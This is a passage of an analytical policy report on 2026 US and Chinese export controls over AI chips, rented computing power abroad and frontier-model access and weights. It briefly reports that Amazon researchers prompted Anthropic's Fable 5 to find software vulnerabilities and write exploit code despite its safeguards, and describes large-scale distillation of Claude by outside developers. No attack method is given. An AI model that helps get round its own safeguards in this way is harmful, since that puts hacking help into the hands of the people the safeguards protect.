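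A published rule would not reveal such influence even if it existed, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence against it. Most of what BIS did has ordinary explanations, since the UAE is a military partner and a large investor, and eight American companies gained from the same list. It is harder to explain why BIS named one company, MGX, and promised to view its applications favorably without adding it to the approved list or giving a reason. Congress could test the suspicion by comparing MGX's licenses with those of similar firms that had no dealings with the President's family.

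### Saudi Arabia and the wider offers

Saudi Arabia has made a similar exchange on less favorable terms. In November 2025 it raised its pledge of investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion, and the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. The licenses for the Gulf reportedly required the buyers' countries to match every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Such terms double the capital a buyer has to find. The article concludes that they would double the buyer's costs, which is too strong because the investor owns a share of an American data center that may earn money.

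Saudi buyers still need licenses. Semafor notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the status that the UAE received in July.

In early 2026 the Commerce Department tried to turn the Gulf terms into a general rule. Under its draft, orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized quantities would have needed authorization before applying for a license, and would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. An organization putting 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate security assurances with Washington, and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

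BIS sent the draft to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13 (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). An American official later said the draft had never got past an early stage, although BIS had submitted it as a final rule. The draft set the threshold for talks between governments at 200,000 chips, nearly six times the number the department had approved for Humain. Most countries would therefore have known their terms in advance, and only the largest projects would have been open to negotiation.

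Two other American initiatives offer partners support without fixing how many chips they can have. One is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. Selected companies must still comply with export controls and obtain any required licenses. The program commits the US government to promoting the sales but places no obligations on foreign governments that don't buy.

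Pax Silica is a declaration on supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centers, that the State Department launched with a group of partner countries in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined a month later. The signatories say they will reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't guarantee signatories chip licenses. Singapore was among the first to sign. Eleven months later, BIS listed it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion, and buyers in those countries now generally need licenses for advanced chips.

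### What could end a bilateral deal

The UAE's terms have only one fixed date, April 6, 2027, which applies to two companies but not to the government agencies or the American companies. It falls three months after the new Congress meets, with Democrats controlling both chambers and Warren in line to lead the committee that oversees export controls. Congress can't easily overturn a BIS rule over Trump's veto, but it can summon officials and publish license files, as Mast's committee did with the China approvals. If BIS has to decide on G42's application that spring, it will face much closer scrutiny than in July 2026. Koremenos's argument about expiry dates applies here, because a company with a review coming has a reason to keep a clean record.

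The UAE has pledged to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States. Money already spent on American data centers is hard to withdraw, and delivered chips are equally hard to recall, so each side has some leverage over the other. The United States has more, because it also controls the supply of next-generation chips, which Emirati data centers will need within a few years to stay competitive. That gives Abu Dhabi a good reason to keep its promises, as long as no other country sells comparable chips. Pledges are weaker security than money already spent, since a government can take a decade to spend what it has promised.

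In its published reasons for favoring the UAE, BIS mostly cited the current relationship, including help in the war against Iran, close military ties, and trade. A future president may care less about the war or more about the World Liberty dealings. The UAE partnership also lacks the Senate approval that Nyarko linked to longer-lasting agreements, and BIS could end the exemption as quickly as it created it.

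Other governments will ask for what the UAE has. Saudi Arabia has pledged a comparable sum, and Israel is a closer military partner of the United States. The UAE's own nuclear agreement allowed it to ask to revisit the terms if a neighbor got better ones. The US government will offend partners whose case is about as good as the UAE's if it refuses such requests, but granting them will spread exemptions from country to country and require BIS to check more listed companies in more places.

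The general scheme gave the same grievance on the same day to more than 100 governments and to the chipmakers that hoped to sell to them, and one announcement was enough to satisfy them all. Under separate deals, a government with poor terms has more to gain by negotiating better ones for itself than by campaigning against the whole system. The restrictions are therefore less likely to end all at once, and more likely to weaken as each new deal starts from the last one's concessions. Washington can also tighten terms, but doing so for the UAE would mean telling a particular ally that the United States no longer trusts it.

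## Renting computing power across borders

A Chinese company that can't buy an H200 can still use one in a data center abroad. It can send its code and data to Malaysia, train a model on chips there, and download the result. This looked legal for about three years after BIS widened its chip controls in October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably carried some of those chips on to China, but a company that could rent lawfully had less reason to smuggle.

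### Why US law seemed not to cover renting

US export rules govern goods, software and technology. An operator that rents out chips keeps them and sends the customer none of these things. According to WilmerHale, BIS had therefore advised that providing computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR", its export regulations.

The October 2023 rule made it less certain whether renting out computing power across borders needed a license. It required a license for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, which could cover more than chips sent "to" that entity. The rule didn't state whether it covered computing power delivered over a network. When BIS confirmed in 2026 that Chinese-owned buyers abroad needed licenses, it also reassured "bona fide data center operators", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license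 requirements* (2026).

Many in Congress thought the law had a gap. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told colleagues that controls on physical exports still let China reach American technology "through the cloud", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed his bill to close the gap, but the Senate has not. BIS had pressed for the legislation.

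In November 2026 BIS took a different view, writing that the 2023 control had never been limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies. It said the control also covered chips supplied on a Chinese company's behalf, for instance if that company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. Under this reading, a data center built mainly for one Chinese tenant in 2024 would have been in violation from the start. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Its reading fits the word "for" but is hard to reconcile with its own advice on computing services and its support for Lawler's bill.

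Earlier that month, NVIDIA had told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A percentage limit does little to restrict a large operator, because one with 100,000 H200s could rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese company and stay under half.

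### The threshold in chips

Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier also needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

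An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the 12,000,000 threshold. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, they would cost roughly $20 million. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers, according to National Law Review's calculations.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
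| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba in China itself, about 99 times the threshold, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice the threshold's computing power each year without a license. Because BIS set the threshold as a fixed number, it will cover ever smaller installations as chips get faster, giving operators a growing reason to ask for a higher one.

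TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that runs 700 H200s for a year does about 18 times as much computing as one that runs 2,000 for a week, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

Lawyers also word the limit differently. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for restricted "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to power for "a" restricted company. An operator with ten Chinese customers using 100 H200s each has crossed the limit if it applies to all such customers together, but is far below it if it applies to each customer separately.

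An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources or workloads "as a unified whole", whether the link is physical or digital. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of four unrelated operators, 2,800 in all, without any operator exceeding the limit. If it connected the four sites to train a single model, they might count as linked, though each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

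The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because a chip installed there hasn't been exported. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H200s in Texas, while an operator in Japan would need a license to supply the same service. American authorities can at least inspect a data center in Texas.

### Learning who the customers are

Chip suppliers now have to ask about their customers' customers as well as their customers. BIS expects a supplier to obtain a data center's checks on its own customers and be able to hand them over. Those checks include whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

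If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships. Under US export rules, "knowledge" already includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, but a supplier could still benefit from asking few questions. The presumption removes most of that benefit. It is much less effective when a data center provides a false customer list, because the supplier then has paperwork showing that it asked.

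The checks extend to customers with no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power used by companies such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. An operator would have to find out what its customers do with their models after training them.

An exporter that ships without a license must warn the recipient that serving restricted companies above the threshold would need BIS authorization. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, because BIS treats taking on such customers later as a "transfer" even though the chips haven't moved. BIS relies on this interpretation to regulate a service through the goods that provide it. American operators abroad must follow the same rules. WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule, particularly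 as Congress has not passed the bill that would have supplied it.

Many data center operators in Malaysia are far from able to answer the questions. Five days after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the country's trade ministry had no details about the data centers' customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose them, and confidentiality agreements bind most operators, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research. In colocation, where the operator supplies the building and tenants bring their own computers, the operator may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, so a legal duty to disclose may well arrive after the American deadline in February.

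### An exemption for recommendations

The license requirement doesn't apply if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, and any system that incorporates a model built to do so. An online shop that added a chatbot to its product suggestions could lose the exemption.

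Anyone using the exemption must send BIS a report naming the restricted company, the aggregate TPP and the checks made. The exemption is useful to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose shopping and video services depend on recommendations. But a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, and the operator would usually have to take the customer's word that it wasn't.

### Operators already serving Chinese companies

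A data center that was already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS didn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12,000,000 threshold.

BIS will review applications case by case. No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides one. Operators have no more time before the deadline than a license decision can officially take, and NVIDIA says its H200 approvals took far longer. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting in February, when it would have to cut off its Chinese customers or risk punishment.

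The legal basis for punishing an existing operator is less clear than for a new one. A data center whose customers haven't changed has made no "transfer" since November, and WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the new license would lift. According to Legal 500, operators that miss the deadline face future export restrictions. That threat may be enough to make them comply, because an operator that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers of every nationality.

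### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment to BIS each month. The reports identify the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination, according to National Law Review. (The UAE has a separate requirement, with its own list of exempt buyers.)

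The table compares what different operators need before they can receive new top-tier chips, leaving aside the recommender exemption.

| Operator | Location | Computing power for restricted companies | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| American or Malaysian | Japan | Up to 12,000,000 TPP | Not required |
| American | Malaysia | Up to 12,000,000 TPP | Not required, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Malaysian | Malaysia | None | Required |
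| American or Malaysian | Either | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Required |
| Chinese | Either | Any amount | Required, with a presumption of denial |

A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers thus needs a license to build in Malaysia, while an American competitor there does not. This favors American companies, but it also places the chips with operators that US authorities can reach more easily. Officials reviewing a license application for one of the five countries will consider how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, so an operator's chances of approval depend partly on its government's conduct.

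A Chinese company has a better chance of getting access to chips abroad by renting them than by buying them. Its own application to put chips in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial, but another company's application to rent chips to it would get case-by-case review, at least if the Chinese company uses no more than half of the data center. The difference is sound because an operator can end a mistaken rental, which is not possible once a chip has been delivered.

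BIS also threatened governments, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export status. Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Carrying out the threat against a country where Google is building a $15 billion project would be awkward for Washington, but officials can apply the same pressure quietly by leaving license applications undecided.

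### How long the rule may last

The ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies had been in force for more than three years before BIS wrote rental limits into its regulations. During that time, officials kept refusing applications for the newest chips, but Chinese companies could still train models on them by renting computing power abroad. For a company able to rent enough capacity, the ban barely limited its ability to train models, which is what matters most to national security. Renting was still less reliable than owning chips, because Washington could restrict it later, as it now has.

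BIS will decide the licenses, although the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Asked about the tension between Treasury and Commerce over restricting one Southeast Asian cloud company, Trump said he understood "both sides of it" and suggested that Commerce might have delayed to protect relations with China. Treasury doesn't normally review license applications, so officials who had reservations about the rule could have more influence over its enforcement than those who wrote it. Under case-by-case review, they could weaken the rule considerably without amending it.

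China has also asked for relief. Its foreign ministry called the rental rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the understanding between the two governments. Beijing has already obtained a suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Like the rental rule, that was an interim final rule, which BIS puts into effect before inviting comments. Lifting the rental limits would be a tempting concession for Washington in another round of talks because it could restore them later, although Chinese companies would keep any models they had trained in the meantime.

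Comments on the rental rule are due by January 18, 2027, and BIS can amend the rule afterward. Operators have many changes to request, including a definition of "significant" and a clear statement of whether to add Chinese customers together. But existing operators must have their licenses 30 days after comments close, so most will have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before they know what the final rule requires.

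## Access to frontier models and transfer of their weights

A foreign company that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a model can use someone else's, either over a network or by obtaining the weights. The United States and China have taken opposite approaches. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two American models, and in November BIS dropped its control on weights. In October China proposed to control the weights of its best models while leaving foreigners free to use those models over a network. Each approach fits what the country's companies offer. The leading American developers sell access and keep their weights private, while Chinese developers often publish theirs.

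### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign person could use either model. US export law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),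 so it switched both models off for all customers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce required a license for foreign users | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted trusted partners | No customers | About 100 organizations |
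| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the requirement | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Anyone | Approved US organizations |

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

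All this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was shut down. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown kept nothing from hackers, because the chance that they could get the same help elsewhere (b in the earlier calculation) was close to 1.

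Officials still had a reasonable case for acting first, though it weakened with each day of testing. They couldn't find out in one afternoon whether the Amazon method would unlock more dangerous abilities, and restoring access later is easy.

The June 26 letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. About 100 organizations reportedly regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). For four days, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while the safer version stayed off. This was understandable because officials knew who the Mythos users were but could not vet the general public.

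On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and a share of its computing power for government testing.

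Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release and stated that it created no licensing requirement. For a few weeks, the letter gave the department the approval power that the order had ruled out.

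### The legal grounds

Commerce cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in BIS regulations, lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

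Neither power clearly covers people typing questions into a model. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce didn't say what that item was. Commerce had previously controlled weights, but never a model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner.

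A narrower order would have matched the stated danger better, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic's customers that evening because the company couldn't tell Russian users from Canadian ones.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the government's powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. Commerce withdrew the requirement before a court settled any of these questions, so the department can use the same arguments again. Its November rule on data centers covered remote users through controls on chips, a different legal route, and doesn't resolve whether access to a model is an export.

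The Fable order ended without a court judgment, as did the license requirement for NVIDIA's H20 chip a year earlier. In each case, one large American company negotiated directly with the administration. Both cases are evidence against National Law Review's July conclusion that US restrictions on AI, which take effect at once, require a lawsuit to undo. A lawsuit may still be the only option for customers like Legion, which had no part in the negotiations.

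### Who can use Mythos and later models

Since July 1, foreign customers have been able to use Fable 5 again without a license. Commerce lifted the license requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, but Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organizations that the government had approved, and said it was still working with officials on access for other partners, including foreign ones. In July the model was still limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to selected organizations doing defensive security work.

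The three measures of durability therefore give different results here. The written restriction on Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Many foreign organizations that might want the model have lacked access for much longer, although no published rule bars them from using it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without a letter. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released the model first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". According to National Law Review, OpenAI also reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers. Both companies have since released newer models to the public.

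This is a kind of case-by-case review outside the licensing system. An exporter that applies to BIS has deadlines, a right of appeal and a written standard. Under the executive order, reviews can take up to 30 days, and the government had not published definitions or procedures by summer. A developer may decline to take part, but after June 12 it knows what the government can do with 90 minutes' notice. Arrangements like this can last as long as developers need the administration's goodwill, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when the terms change.

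### The control on closed weights

Before June 2026, the American government's main attempt to restrict models concerned their weights. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the closed, or unpublished, weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need about 117 days to reach that total.

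A leaked draft of the rule set the threshold at 10^26 operations because government experts believed that models trained on that much compute would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*. When BIS published the rule, officials also cited offensive hacking, mass surveillance and human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

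Under the rule, a developer needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials were to presume denial outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States if a company trained the model abroad in a facility built around American AI chips. A developer in Abu Dhabi could have needed American permission to send its own model to a customer in Brazil.

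National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS could revive the unenforced control at any time without a new rule or notice. It also found that the only mention of non-enforcement in the Federal Register covered chips but not weights. A developer that sent closed weights abroad while the control was unenforced was therefore relying on a press release.

The November 2026 rule removed the control on closed weights, but several weaker controls remain. General export restrictions, such as the one concerning foreign military intelligence, can still apply to weights. H200 buyers in China who rent out computing power need permission before passing on the weights of models trained on those chips. BIS can also send another is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use the temporary category for newly identified items.

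If a developer that now keeps its weights private decided to sell them abroad, the government would probably have to act by letter. The June order shows that it can do so within hours, but a letter helps only if it arrives before the transfer.

### China's draft

China keeps a catalog of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The 2023 edition, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, has one list of technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances and a much longer list of restricted ones. On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in Announcement No. 48 (official text in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

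The prohibitions mostly depend on a technology's inputs or intended use. They cover models offered as services that were trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law. They also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance AI agents for defense or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the entries in English.

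A model trained on "important data", the class below, would need only a license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model doesn't need even a license if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, including that the model doesn't reproduce the important data. A training set of 10 trillion words could therefore include up to 10 billion words of important data. Foreign officials would have trouble checking this proportion, and Chinese officials will probably depend on the developer's records.

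A separate license requirement covers the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of frontier models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applied these tests to the models available in October.

| Test | Chinese models that met it | Likely effect over time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Covers more models as training grows |
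| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Covers more models as they grow, unless developers stay below the line |
| Global top 10 in certain capabilities | Depends on the ranking | Stays with the leaders, whatever their size |

The operations test adopted the threshold from the US Diffusion Rule a month before BIS deleted it. The test has little effect in China for now because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Many of them use designs that run only a small part of a large model for each request, which reduces the computing needed for training but not the parameter count. The parameter test covers those models, but a developer can avoid it by designing a model with fewer parameters. Z.AI, a Beijing developer, planned its next flagship at roughly 3 trillion parameters. In November it released a model with 750 billion, which it says performs as well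 as models of 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The ranking test is much harder to avoid and harder to apply. It counts overall performance, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the ministries did not say whose rankings count. A developer could be restricted because its model ranks high on one narrow measure. Since the test applies at the time of export, a model that needs a license in March might not need one in September if competitors have overtaken it. No official has to approve this loosening, so this is the one test that could stay in the catalog for years without amendment and still cover only the leading models.

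### Letting users in while keeping weights home

The commerce ministry said that control depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The same model can therefore be treated very differently.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (the channel by which other software sends requests), a website or an app | Not controlled |
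| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not controlled |
| Through the developer's first publication of the weights | License, which can be automatic |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | License |

Under these terms, a company could publish its weights worldwide more easily than it could install them privately for one customer in Germany. That makes no sense as a way to keep technology from foreigners, but it fits a government that wants Chinese models to spread and wants to know who is buying the unpublished parts. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and notes that publishing weights does not reveal training data or training code.

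An automatic license also gives the government a reserve power. Developers would get used to filing before each open release, and a later government could start refusing licenses without changing the catalog. Controls could also loosen, since the ministry promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

The ministry said that API access to restricted models falls outside the controls, but it did not address prohibited models. The core-data ban covers models "provided as services", so it is unclear whether a developer that trained a model on core data could offer it to foreigners even through a website.

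China's draft would also provide additional help with exports for training, technology sharing and rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The draft doesn't sort countries into groups as the Diffusion Rule did, but membership could come to serve the same purpose.

### After the comment period

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalog comes into force, exporters must register before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing their use to a foreign party, or passing control of them to a foreign owner. The requirement also covers exports that were under way on October 16. Exporters must judge whether it applies to them, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

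ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalog that came with interim registration. ChinaTalk traces the provision on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new terms, they could stop a similar sale on export grounds.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to an account affiliated with state television. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. Two registrations in six days suggest that officials did not intend to block releases, though an announcement through state media was likely to feature easy cases.

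Comments closed on November 15. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the state newspaper Global Times, then defended the proposal as a routine revision aimed at no particular country. On December 3, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal. The registration duty ends only when the final catalog arrives, so a delay extends it.

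Developers have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. These steps followed the proposed ban on malicious-code technology, but the proposal may not have caused all of them. Z.AI had already reviewed GLM-5.3 for security before publishing its weights in August, and a company can also withhold weights to charge for access. ChinaTalk expected the draft to encourage developers to rush out the weights of large models instead, before the license requirement takes effect.

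### Companies that choose their own customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, including China, in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than 50 percent owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. BIS adopted a similar ownership threshold in its affiliates rule later that month.

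A ban in the terms of service stops only the customers that a company can identify. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the written ban did little to stop these developers, even though it was in force throughout.

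Both companies have improved their detection. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly why its flagship GLM-5.5 missed a planned November release. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 benefited from distillation. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects such safeguards to slow mainly the updates Chinese companies release between flagships, since these depend on the later stages of training. Limits on rented chips would delay the flagships more, he told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

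Distillation gives these companies a motive to restrict access that chip sellers lack, because selling model access to a rival developer may help it train a competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a commercial reason to keep Chinese developers out even if Washington loses interest in restricting them, though this reason applies much less to a Chinese bank or hospital.

### Revocable access and irrevocable weights

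| Restriction | Kind of term | Time in force | Can the supplier undo a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | License for every foreign user | 18 days | Yes, by closing accounts |
| US control on closed weights | License, usually refused outside allied countries | 22 months, without enforcement | No |
| China's interim registration | Registration before export | Since October 16, 2026 | No |
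| China's proposed prohibitions and licenses | Both kinds | Still a draft | Not for weights |
| Companies' bans on Chinese users | Blanket, by country or ownership | Since July 2024 or earlier | Yes, except for answers already collected |

A supplier can end access to a model at any time, so a government loses little by allowing it provisionally. Officials can approve customers one by one, monitor their use and cut off those who misuse the model. A blanket ban on access is also easy to drop, because the government can bring it back. In less than three weeks, the June order went from a total stop to a list of approved users and was then lifted. Each step was easy to take partly because officials could easily reverse it.

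A single leak of a model's weights could let them spread to anyone. In a hypothetical case where each foreign company holding the weights has a 5 percent chance per year of losing them to a thief or a careless employee, the chance of at least one leak within a year among ten holders is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Ten chip buyers with the same failure rate would put only their own chips at risk. Approving transfers case by case is therefore more dangerous for weights than for chips, even if officials judge each applicant equally well, because each approval adds to the risk from earlier ones.

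However, the weights don't have to stay secret forever. CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.AI had published a month earlier, was comparable overall to an American model about six months old. In May it had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leaders. If gaps of that size continue, refusing to export a leading model's weights protects its general abilities for less than a year before something similar is free to download. Over eight months, the ten holders in the example have a 29 percent chance of a leak. Some dangerous abilities may stay scarce for longer, since developers can remove them before publishing, as Tencent and Moonshot did.

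Beijing could tighten its licensing later and block the next open model, but it could not withdraw GLM-5.2, which Z.AI has already released under a license that lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

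## How buyers, sellers and host countries move business elsewhere

A foreign customer who loses access to an American model can download GLM-5.2 the same day, but a Chinese company that can't get American chips has to wait for replacements and depends on what Chinese factories can produce.

### Chinese chips in place of American ones

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators (chips specialized for training and running AI models) in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Baptista and Pan report the count, from the market research firm IDC, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The change in the total is calculated from IDC's other figures.

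| Chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Units | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 678,000 | −44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | Nearly doubled |
| All GPUs, including NVIDIA's | 991,000 | −26% |
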